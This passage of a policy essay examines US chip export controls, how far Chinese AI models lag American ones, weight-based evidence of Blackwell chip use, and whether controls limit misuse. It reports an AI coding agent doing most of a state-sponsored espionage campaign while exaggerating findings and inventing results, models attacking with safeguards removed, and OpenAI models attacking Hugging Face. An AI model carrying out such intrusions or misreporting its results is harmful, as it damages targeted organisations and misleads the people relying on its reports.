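| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 96% |
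| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 99% |

Most of the gap comes from three tests: CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. CAISI gives each field equal weight, and two of these tests are each alone in their field, so the three carry half the weight of all nine. Outsiders cannot check the PortBench or ARC-AGI-2 tasks because neither set is public. CAISI also estimated the score on CTF-Archive-Diamond, the hacking test, from a subset of its tasks. CAISI is part of the department that writes the export rules, so critics have a reason to want the tests repeated elsewhere.

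On the tests that DeepSeek selected and reported, V4 looked about level with American models two months old. The lag was eight months on CAISI's tests, and this longer figure is probably the better guide to how the model handles unfamiliar work. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. It also used hidden tests, which are harder for a developer to prepare for.

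Two months later the gap looked a little smaller. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that Chinese model, released in June 2026, as similar overall to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between two much newer Claude models from Anthropic in coding. On PortBench, however, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.8, the stronger of the two, scored 61 per cent. The comparison did not include the weaker one.

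Moonshot's Kimi K3 then caused a bigger stir in July. American officials and executives had been reassured by estimates of a six-to-twelve-month lead, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), but now a Chinese model was first on a popular ranking. The ranking covered only web page design and relied on users' preferences. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* contrasted it with Epoch AI's result on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Kimi K3 solved about 39 per cent, while some American models solved close to 90. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it was also well behind in hacking. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated that it was four months or more behind overall, with a median guess of six.

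Moonshot's next model shows how much the answer depends on the test. Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced on 23 October 2026, came within 3 points of the leader on a widely used index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Four days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the index with a version that gives 60 per cent of its weight to tests with private questions or answers. The gap grew to 12 points, with Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

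The new version of the index also contains harder science, so Moonshot did not necessarily train its model to do well on public tests. In Moonshot's own scores, which IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reproduces, the model is level with Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test. It is 25 points behind on scientific research tasks and 22 behind on a set of expert questions, both among the tests added in the new version. If the index is a plain weighted average, those two tests account for about half of the 12-point gap. The top score had also risen by mid-November, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

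The Chinese evaluation group SuperCLUE also ranked an American model first. In its November ranking, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 73.6 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 61.5, according to HK01's *最新AI模型排名出爐 Gemini力壓GPT登頂 DeepSeek跌出三甲* (2026).

| Chinese or open-weight models | Lag behind the leader | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 | Epoch AI, January 2026 |
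| Open-weight models of any country | About 3 months on average | Epoch AI, October 2025 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months | CAISI's matching of models |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | At least 4 months, probably 6 | thezvi |

Epoch AI's two averages use the same index, which combines many tests. The open-weight figure is lower partly because it includes American models, such as Meta's Llama series, so it doesn't measure how far China is behind. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gives a figure of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro but does not name the American model that Kimi matched.

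Measured in months, the lag may be shrinking. The British government's AI Security Institute put it at six to ten months for most of 2025 and later at four to seven, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, though the institute's study covered only hacking tasks. All these figures compare release dates, so the true lag is longer than measured if an American company keeps a finished model in-house for months.

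### The lag that a chip shortage would produce

A simple calculation shows what lag to expect from a shortage of compute alone. Suppose the leader's effective compute (its chips multiplied by the gain from better methods) grows by a factor of G each year, and a follower with the same methods always has 1/k as much. The follower then has the effective compute that the leader had T years ago, where G^T = k, so T = ln k / ln G.

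A reasonable starting value for k, the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's, is about 7, since Epoch AI's customs-based estimate placed 72 per cent of recent AI compute in the United States and 10 per cent in China. G is the yearly growth in effective compute. Suppose that each year the compute in frontier training runs grows fivefold and better methods triple what each chip achieves, which makes G 15. The lag is then ln 7 / ln 15 = 0.72 years, or 8.6 months. If the leader stopped adding chips and only methods improved, G would be 3 and the same shortage would produce a lag of 21 months.

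| Leader's advantage in compute (k) | Lag if G = 3 | Lag if G = 15 | Lag if G = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 12 months | 4.9 months | 2.3 months |
| 7 times | 21 months | 8.6 months | 4.1 months |
| 20 times | 33 months | 13 months | 6.3 months |

Because the lag is logarithmic, it is fairly insensitive to the size of the shortage. At G = 15, halving the follower's compute adds only about three months. Taking away all the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which ChinaTalk estimates are over a third of their total, would add about two months. A control can therefore be very effective at denying chips but add only a modest delay.

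The formula also implies that a shorter lag need not mean China is catching up. If progress speeds up while k stays at 7, the lag in months shrinks, but the follower still has a seventh of the leader's effective compute. The blogger thezvi made the same point about Kimi K3, arguing that the gap covers fewer months than before but more progress happens in each one.

The result of 8.6 months is close to what CAISI measured for DeepSeek V4, which is suggestive but proves little about cause. The values k = 2 and G = 3 give 7.6 months, and k = 50 and G = 300 give 8.2, so the measured lag is compatible with a small shortage or an enormous one. The calculation also rests on assumptions that are only roughly true:

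- Both sides use equally good methods and learn of improvements at the same time.
- Effective compute alone determines capability, so data, staff and management make no difference.
- The leader's advantage stays constant. If the follower's share of compute falls every year, the lag grows.
- National totals reflect what a single laboratory can put into a single model.

The last assumption is the weakest. A country's chips are also used to serve customers, recommend videos and run experiments that fail. A laboratory that concentrates its chips on one model can do better than the national ratio suggests.

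### How followers catch up

Algorithmic progress helps followers catch up, but estimates of its speed vary widely. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year. Aaron Scher reached a far higher figure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) by comparing the training compute of models that got similar scores on capability tests at different dates.

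These estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things. Models can improve at a test through better training examples, or by learning from a stronger model's answers, without getting much better at predicting ordinary text. Scher's figure also measures the resources needed to repeat what somebody has already done. A follower knows that the level is reachable and often knows roughly how to reach it, so its savings can be much larger than the gains available at the frontier. The column for G = 300 in the table above (fivefold growth in chips times 60) therefore probably exaggerates how fast the leader advances.

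Moonshot claims that two design changes made Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 at turning compute and data into capability, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model*. About a year separated the two models, so the claim is in line with the lower estimates of algorithmic progress. If Moonshot alone had the improvement, it would be worth about four months at G = 15. But Moonshot and American laboratories can read about each other's methods equally easily.

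Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The developer sends a strong model many thousands of questions, collects the answers and reasoning, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This takes much less computing power than letting a model find good solutions by trial and error. Inc. Russia reports that the White House accused Moonshot of training on the outputs of an Anthropic model. Moonshot denies that Kimi K3 is a copy of existing models and credits its own design work.

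The most plausible view is thezvi's, that distillation from Claude contributed to Kimi K3 but does not come close to fully explaining it. A model trained on another model's answers still needs a capable base, and Kimi K3 was the largest open-weight model anyone had built when it launched. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, treats Kimi K3.1 Pro as proof that Chinese progress doesn't depend on distillation, since it improved after American companies had tightened their defences. That improvement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with further training, as Franzen (2026) explains in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. It therefore keeps whatever K3 learned from other models, and answers collected earlier remain usable.

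Distillation also complicates the formula. If a follower learns mainly from the leader's released models, its lag depends on how quickly it can collect those models' answers and train on them, and the ratio of chips matters less. It might stay five months behind whether it had a third of the leader's compute or a tenth. It could hardly overtake the leader this way, though, and cutting off its supply of answers would be up to the companies that run the models.

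### Whether efficiency helps the leader or the follower

Pilz, Heim and Brown argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that chip controls will not necessarily fail in the end, even if better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. They distinguish an access effect, in which more developers can reach a given level of performance, from a performance effect, in which each developer gets more from the compute it already has. If methods become ten times as efficient, a developer with 10^24 FLOP can train a model that used to take 10^25, but a leader with 10^26 FLOP can train one that would have taken 10^27. The leader still has a hundred times as much effective compute and will usually discover new capabilities first.

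They argue that controls can preserve a lead but can't keep any particular capability scarce for long, so they want governments to use the time before a dangerous capability spreads to prepare defences against it.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) that a lead in computing power will lose its value. They start from the power law relating compute to prediction error, in which a model's error is roughly E + A × C^−α. Here C is effective compute, A and α are constants, and E is a floor that no amount of compute can lower. The leader's error can't fall below E, so its advantage can't exceed the gap between the follower's error and E. That gap shrinks as long as the follower's effective compute keeps growing, even if the leader's grows much faster.

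If α is 0.15, for example, a follower with a seventh of the leader's compute has about 34 per cent more avoidable error. If the leader's avoidable error is 0.30, the follower's is 0.40. After both increase their effective compute a thousandfold, their avoidable error falls to about 0.11 and 0.14, and the difference between them shrinks from 0.10 to under 0.04.

The mathematics is sound, but it's unclear whether a small difference in prediction error means a small difference in usefulness. On a 100-step task where any mistake means failure, a model that errs on 1 per cent of steps succeeds 37 per cent of the time, and one that errs on 2 per cent succeeds 13 per cent. The argument also depends on a fixed training objective, predicting a given body of text, whereas developers now put much of their effort into training after that stage. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites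 an estimate that this later training will take 55 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute by late 2026, up from about 5 per cent in early 2024.

The test results of 2026 fit both papers to some extent. DeepSeek V4 nearly matched the best models on school-level competition mathematics, where top scores are close to the maximum. The Chinese models were far behind on research-level mathematics and the harder science tests. Gundlach and colleagues predict convergence on old tasks, but the leaders keep finding new tasks on which more compute still helps, and those are the tasks that worry governments most.

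### Blackwell traces in Chinese models

The measured lag would be weak evidence of what controls can achieve if Chinese laboratories had the restricted chips all along. On 12 November 2026 Unemployment Labs, a nonprofit research group led by former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, published evidence that several of them did. *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* found traces of Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100 and H200, in the published weights of six Chinese models: two from DeepSeek, two from Moonshot, one from MiniMax and one from Ant Group. Blackwell chips need an American licence for export to China, and nobody has reported one.

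The method relies on a model's initial weights. Before training, software sets these to random-looking values, which an algorithm called Philox calculates from a starting number, the seed. The same seed always gives the same sequence of values, but a chip's cores do this work in parallel, and the number of cores affects which value ends up in which position. The B200 and B300 have 148 cores and the GB200 and GB300 have 152, so the same seed produces one arrangement on the first pair and a different one on the second.

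Training then adjusts the weights but does not completely erase their starting values. With billions of weights to compare, even a faint resemblance to those values stands out from chance. The researchers tried about 6 trillion combinations of seed and arrangement. The best accidental match among that many should reach about 8 sigma, a measure of distance from ordinary random variation. The strongest match for each of the six models was between 49 and 1,385 sigma.

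They also checked the method against 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it was right each time. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, they reproduced the starting values on physical Blackwell chips. The only alternative they could think of was specially configured AMD hardware, which also needs an export licence for China. They ruled it out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and thought it very unlikely for the others. Because the weights are public, other researchers can repeat the work.

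The six models count as five separate cases because Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same seed as Kimi K3. All five are recent. DeepSeek's V3 (December 2024) and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) both show the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H800 and H200. The change to Blackwell came with models released from April 2026 on.

The traces show which chips created the starting values. They don't prove that the same chips did all the training, although switching hardware straight afterwards would be odd. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code has mostly Hopper-era weights and a small part that matches Blackwell, so one model can carry traces of more than one chip generation.

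The traces also don't show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law. The companies may have rented them in a country such as Malaysia, which was mostly legal at the time (Mahadik, 2026). The American government has alleged that Moonshot both bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds, according to *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026). Smuggled chips would point to weak enforcement, while rented ones would mean that the rules allowed what they were supposed to prevent.

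Unemployment Labs estimates that Kimi K3's final training run needed 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell chips for two to three months, or at most 8,000. A Blackwell chip does about 2.3 times as much arithmetic as an H100, so even 8,000 would be less than 1 per cent of the compute that ChinaTalk attributes to Chinese companies. The final training run is only part of what a laboratory needs, but controls that let through a small fraction of the world's chips can still let through enough for a strong model.

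### Models trained without Nvidia

Some Chinese developers say they no longer need American chips for training. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on large systems of specialised AI chips. Unemployment Labs found no Nvidia traces in the weights, which supports Meituan's account but does not identify the chips. The speech-technology company iFlytek has made similar claims for its Spark models, which it trains on Huawei hardware.

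These models show that training on Chinese chips is possible, which DeepSeek had failed to do with Huawei's, but not yet that it produces competitive models. LongCat and Spark both appear in SuperCLUE's November ranking, but HK01 names neither among the models in the top six places. Four years after the first controls, the Chinese laboratories with the strongest models were still using Nvidia chips to begin training them.

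Differences among Nvidia's Chinese users are harder to interpret. The newest Z.ai models that Unemployment Labs could read all showed traces of Hopper chips. CAISI put Z.ai's GLM-5.2 about six months behind the frontier and DeepSeek V4, which was started on the newer Blackwell chips, about eight. SuperCLUE, however, ranked Moonshot and DeepSeek ahead of Z.ai, while MiniMax, which also used Blackwell, tied with StepFun, which used Hopper. The comparison is crude because nobody knows how many chips each company had, but it does not suggest that having the newest generation of chips matters more than how a laboratory uses the chips it has.

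### Do the controls slow China down?

Supporters of the controls can read this evidence as showing that the controls work, even though some chips get through. Chinese models have trailed American ones throughout, and laboratories that could get Blackwell chips took them despite strong commercial and political reasons to prefer domestic ones. Qian argues that advanced chips and memory are the binding constraint on Chinese AI, and that plentiful electricity can't make up for the shortage. The shortage may also affect researchers, who have less freedom to try new ideas. Kimi K3 was slow and hard to access at release, as one would expect if its developer could train a strong model but had too few chips to serve everyone who wanted it.

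Critics can cite the same lag as evidence that the controls have failed, since after four years of restrictions China is only a few months behind and has strong models that anyone can download. The controls may also have pushed Chinese companies to build alternative chips sooner, as Jensen Huang argued while running Nvidia. Huawei is reportedly working with DeepSeek on its next AI chips, which Mahadik says should be ready in early 2027.

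The claim of faster self-sufficiency may prove right in the long run, but Huawei's output is still a few per cent of Nvidia's, and the best Chinese models do not appear to depend on its chips for training. Leakage better explains China's progress so far. Smuggled and rented chips make up about half of ChinaTalk's total, and without them the leader's advantage in compute would have been roughly twice as large. That would have lengthened the lag by about three months, according to the formula above with G at 15.

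The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much the controls slow China despite the leaks. If China had received half of the 3.4 million H100e that companies asked to ship there by May 2026, its lag would have been about two months shorter. If it had received all of them, the lag would have been about three and a half months shorter. The shortage probably holds China back by that much, but China's own import restrictions cause some of the delay.

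The rest of the lag might exist without any controls. Chinese AI companies earn far less than American ones. Qian reports that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025 and that Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much. Plentiful compute also doesn't guarantee first place. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but in late October its best model scored 50 on the Artificial Analysis index, 8 points behind Anthropic's and only 4 ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro. A newer Google model briefly led the index in November.

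Nobody can observe how Chinese laboratories would have done with free access to chips. There is no earlier period to compare with, because OpenAI launched ChatGPT less than two months after the first controls, and the race to build such models has taken place almost entirely under those controls. Washington also adjusts the controls in response to Chinese progress. If it tightens them whenever a Chinese model does well, strong Chinese models and strict controls will appear together even if the controls are effective. Engineers at DeepSeek and Moonshot might also have worked less hard on efficiency if they could have bought all the chips they wanted.

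The remote-access rule may provide a better test, since it threatens a large source of compute at once. In late November, EconoTimes reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.5, expected that month, might slip to 2027, and that the wait for Moonshot's next model could grow from six months to a year or more. If those delays happen while companies with their own chips in China stay on schedule, that would be the clearest sign so far that compute supply is what holds the Chinese laboratories back.

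## Does control of chips prevent misuse?

Chip controls do little to stop anyone from misusing an AI model that already exists, because running a model takes far less hardware than training one. The controls may still delay dangerous models, and a shortage of chips limits how much harm an attacker can attempt at once.

### Training a model and running it

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a cluster of only a few can run the finished model. Most of the difference comes from the amount of text processed, which is measured in tokens (words or parts of words). As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per active weight for each token, and running the model takes about two.

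Suppose a developer trains a model on 30 trillion tokens. The training takes as much arithmetic as writing 90 trillion tokens, which would take one copy of the model about 57,000 years at 50 tokens a second. To finish within months, the developer has to divide the work among thousands of chips. Someone who only wants to use the model needs enough chips to hold it in memory.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 still needs a lot of memory. It has 2.8 trillion weights, most stored in 4 bits (half a byte) each, so they take up about 1.4 terabytes. Hyperstack, a company that rents out AI chips, measured the files at 1,561 gigabytes. K3 is divided into 896 sub-networks, or experts, and uses only 16 for any one token. But 快刀青衣 (2026) explains in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账* that all 896 have to stay in fast memory for the model to respond quickly.

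The model's 1,561 gigabytes would fill 19.5 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. The cloud company DigitalOcean puts the minimum at 19 H100s, or 11 H200s, which have 141 gigabytes each. Processing text takes additional memory, so a usable system requires more chips. Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 H100s at a rental price of $64 an hour, or about $46,000 for 30 days. That is $2 per chip-hour, which seems typical, since GMI Cloud's *Which GPU clouds support Kimi K2 and the latest open source LLMs* advertises the same rate.

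Hyperstack's system was smaller than some recommended ones. NVIDIA's *Kimi K3* gives instructions for 32 H200s or 16 of the newer GB200s. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips, which 快刀青衣 estimates would cost over 17 million yuan (about $2.4 million) and draw 45 kilowatts. Raymond (2026), in *2.8兆パラメータAI「Kimi K3」公開 動かすには1億円超級サーバが必要？*, thinks a server with 12 to 16 H200s would be enough and would cost 100 to 200 million yen. Few individuals could afford to buy any of these systems, but a moderately successful criminal group could rent one for a month.

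Eight Blackwell B300 chips are enough to run K3, less than half a per cent of the number that Unemployment Labs estimated for the model's final training run.

Some harmful uses need very little computing power. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) points out that the Ukrainian military runs models with only millions of weights on small computers about one-fourteenth as powerful as an H200 chip. It concludes that the compute used to train a model is a poor measure of how dangerous the model is. This is convincing for a narrow task such as recognising objects in images, but less so for hacking, where the largest models do much better than the rest.

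### How attackers get hold of a model

An attacker can open an account with a company that runs a model, download an open-weight model, or steal the weights of a closed one.

An attacker with an account needs no AI chips, because the model runs on the provider's chips. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group had used its coding agent in this way for espionage against roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic had detected the campaign that September and attributed it with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The model did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and people stepped in at a few decision points. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes the campaign as the first publicly reported case of a largely autonomous cyberattack at scale.

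The campaign succeeded against only a few of its targets. The model also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented results, so the operators had to check its work. Most of what the public knows about the case comes from Anthropic. Woodward and Rogoyski suspect AI companies sometimes advertise the dangers of their models to attract attention and investment. Still, a company has little obvious reason to invent a case in which its own product helped foreign spies.

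Chip controls were irrelevant to this attack. The United States had spent three years trying to keep advanced chips from the Chinese state, but a group working for that state rented access to an American model instead. The price would not have deterred anyone. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that a full attempt at a simulated attack on a company network cost about £65. The best public models completed more than half of that attack, whereas the best models eighteen months earlier had made almost no progress. None completed all of it, and their activity was fairly easy to detect.

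Governments can restrict access to a hosted model directly, though the United States did so clumsily in June 2026. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

An attacker using an open-weight model must find chips, but current rules hardly restrict access to the number needed. The threshold in the remote-access rule is over twenty times what Hyperstack used to run K3. A group based outside the countries under embargo can rent 32 chips much as any small company would. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, says that removing a model's safeguards takes negligible computing power and falls below every regulatory threshold. He adds that customers can make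 similar changes to many hosted models if the provider lets them train the model further.

Chip controls have more influence before a model's weights are published. Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models, and Moonshot and DeepSeek appear to have begun training their latest ones on restricted Blackwell chips. If the controls had kept those chips from them, the models might have been released later or been weaker, and everyone who planned to misuse them would have had to wait. This is the most plausible way chip controls reduce misuse. It also depends on a decision by the developer, because outsiders can download the weights of a model trained on smuggled chips only if the company publishes them.

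An attacker who steals a model's weights does not need the chips used to train it. K3's weights would fit on a portable disk, and a closed model's weights may be about the same size. Meta's first LLaMA model leaked online in March 2023, about a week after the company began sharing it with approved researchers. That model was well behind the frontier, but chip controls would not have stopped a stronger one from leaking either. The controls might limit how many copies a thief could run, but they could also make theft more attractive, since a country that cannot train a model has more to gain by stealing one.

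Stolen copies would also be almost impossible to recover. Barnett argues that nobody could verify the deletion of every copy of a dangerous model, so governments would have to monitor even small clusters of chips. Like Sastry and colleagues, he concludes that governments should intervene before training. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt AI development. But a government that only wanted to prevent misuse would also have to monitor small clusters.

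### What freely available models can do

Easy access to open-weight models matters less if the models are too weak to do much harm. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government testing bodies, measured Kimi K3's hacking ability.

One test was ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. The model is given a flaw and gets credit for how far it progresses towards the most serious outcome, arbitrary code execution, in which an attacker can make the target run any program. The other test was a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and may use up to 100 million tokens.

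| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Tasks ending in arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through the simulated attack | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | Not given | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The 76 per cent in the table comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

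K3 was clearly weaker than the best closed models, but the gap would be smaller for an ordinary attacker than the table shows. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and the public versions refuse many of these tasks. K3 attempted them despite its safeguards. However, the simulated network was easier to attack than a real one. Nobody was defending it, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers had made sure there was a path through it. The testers therefore concluded only that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it a way in.

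They also called the results preliminary. Their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability is based only on ExploitBench, which covers a single piece of software, and ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate. One success in ten is compatible with any true rate from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

A low success rate also protects a target less than it might seem to, because a model can try again. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.9^n, which reaches 90 per cent after 22 attempts. With a 65 per cent chance per attempt, it takes three attempts. On a real network the attempts would not be independent, since a failed one might alert the defenders or show that the weakness isn't there.

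By November the July results were out of date. Moonshot reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 74.7 per cent on ExploitBench, according to results reproduced by IT之家. That was close to the leading American models' average in July, but the newest American models by then scored between 83 and 100 per cent. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* attributes K3.1 Pro's improvement over K3 to extra training, and the model needs about the same hardware to run as K3. Moonshot therefore still needed chips to train the model, but chips were no greater an obstacle to an attacker running it than they had been with K3.

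Moonshot says it removed hacking material from the training data of K3.1 Pro to make the open version less dangerous. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that this reduced the model's score on an internal hacking test from 90.5 to 81.0 per cent. kv.by's *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the original K3 had scored 33.3 per cent on the same test. Nobody outside the company has verified these figures, but if they are right, the extra training added far more hacking ability than the filter took away.

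UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months in hacking. The institute compared models on simulated networks and on 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could solve to ones that need an expert. On the short tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the simulated networks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The institute trusts the first comparison more because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get their best performance.

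The estimate of four to seven months may not hold for the newest capabilities. In April 2026, two closed models showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had ever measured, and GLM-5.2 had not matched them. Moonshot's score for K3.1 Pro suggests open models were catching up with those two models about six months later, but the institute has not published a test of K3.1 Pro.

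### Skill and materials

In biology, a capable model may be of little use to someone who cannot do the laboratory work. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models first matched PhD-level experts on open-ended questions in 2024 and now exceed them by up to 60 per cent, but answering questions is a different skill from laboratory tasks such as growing cells without contaminating them.

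In a randomised trial published in early 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people who could use AI models as well as the internet completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet.

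So few people in either group succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The people with AI did better on most of the individual tasks. For example, 69 per cent of them managed to grow cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others, though that difference could be due to chance. The researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6.

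The trial is fairly good evidence that a lack of practical skill held novices back in 2025, since none of the participants had experience and half had a capable model. It is less informative about more capable models, or about trained biologists, who may need only occasional advice. The participants also had a working laboratory and supplies, which an attacker would have to obtain. Even Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect with money and trained scientists, had trouble making effective weapons in the 1990s.

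If skill and materials are the main obstacles to misuse that requires laboratory work, restricting chips does little to prevent it. Controls on laboratory supplies and on what models will explain address those obstacles more directly. Hacking has no comparable physical stage, so a capable model can bring an attacker much closer to success.

### What compute does limit

Compute limits the scale of an attack because it limits how many copies of a model an attacker can run, how fast they work and how long they keep going. It limits lawful use in the same way. Leung (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* that limited compute forced Moonshot to stop accepting new subscribers.

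The ceiling can be estimated from tests of K3 on Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B200* found that each chip processed 3,976 tokens a second on coding work while every user received 50 a second. At that rate, sixteen chips would process about 5.5 billion tokens a day, enough for 55 runs of 100 million tokens, the limit in the simulated network attack. Each run would cost about $12 at the cloud prices SemiAnalysis uses.

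| Hardware | Runs of 100 million tokens per day |
|---|---|
| 16 B200s, about the minimum for one copy of K3 | 55 |
| 326 B200s, equal to about 750 H100s, the threshold in the remote-access rule | 1,100 |
| 12,000 B200s, equal to about 1 per cent of the compute available to Chinese companies | 41,000 |

These figures are rough, because hacking may use the chips less efficiently than coding, and large installations tend to be more efficient than small ones. The proportions are more reliable than the totals. An attacker with ten times as many chips can make about ten times as many attempts, so a small group can't match a state. But even a single copy could attack dozens of targets a day, more than the thirty or so organisations targeted in the 2025 espionage campaign.

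Chips can generate more tokens in total when they serve each user more slowly. SemiAnalysis measured at most 9,079 tokens a second per chip in any arrangement it tried, more than twice the output per chip when each user received 50 tokens a second. An attacker who can wait could therefore run more attacks at once on the same hardware than one who needs to act before the defenders respond.

Longer runs can also make a model more capable, because it has more chances to find and correct its mistakes. Barnett notes that some dangerous abilities might appear only when a model runs for a very long time on a large cluster. If so, chip controls would limit the kind of harm as well as the amount. The hacking tests do not yet support this, since K3 completed the simulated attack once within a budget that would cost between a few dollars and a few hundred, depending on who supplied the chips.

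A lack of other resources will often stop an attacker before a lack of compute does. People have to choose targets, check the model's claims and use what it steals. The operators of the espionage campaign had access to one of the best models available but still broke into only a few organisations. Better models will probably need less human checking, which would make the supply of chips a more important limit.

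Compute does little to limit how many hacking attempts a state can make. One per cent of China's estimated compute would allow tens of thousands of attempts a day, so a control that halved the national total would barely affect a hacking unit with priority access to the rest. Criminals and terrorists are more limited, but mainly by the price of renting chips, which export controls do little to raise.

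### Time for defenders

Like Pilz, Heim and Brown, UK AISI argues that a delay gives defenders time to prepare, in this case against hacking. The strongest models are closed at first, so defenders can use them to find and fix flaws before attackers get models of similar ability without safeguards. For instance, Anthropic reported that a preview of its most advanced model had found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. The companies that maintain this software could fix those flaws before an open-weight model was able to find them.

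The value of the delay depends on how quickly defenders fix flaws. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software and defenders fix 100 a month. If an open-weight model matches it after four months, 600 flaws remain, and after seven months, 300 remain. If defenders fix only 10 a month, 960 remain after four months and 930 after seven, so the extra time makes almost no difference. Woodward and Rogoyski think AI may already be finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them. If so, hiring more people to fix them would probably help more than a slightly longer delay.

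Defenders also need access to the stronger models while those models are ahead. The American order of June 2026 cut off businesses and governments in allied countries from two of the best without warning. A rule like that can shorten the time allies have to prepare, even though its purpose is security. Open-weight models help defenders too. According to The Decoder, the software company Hugging Face used them to defend itself when OpenAI's models attacked it in July 2026. A control that delays such models delays both attackers and defenders, and which side it hurts more depends on which has better alternatives.

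The argument fails if attackers can use the closed models in the meantime, as the 2025 espionage group did. Chip controls neither detect such users nor protect the weights from theft, so the months they add are useful only if the companies holding the strongest models do both well.

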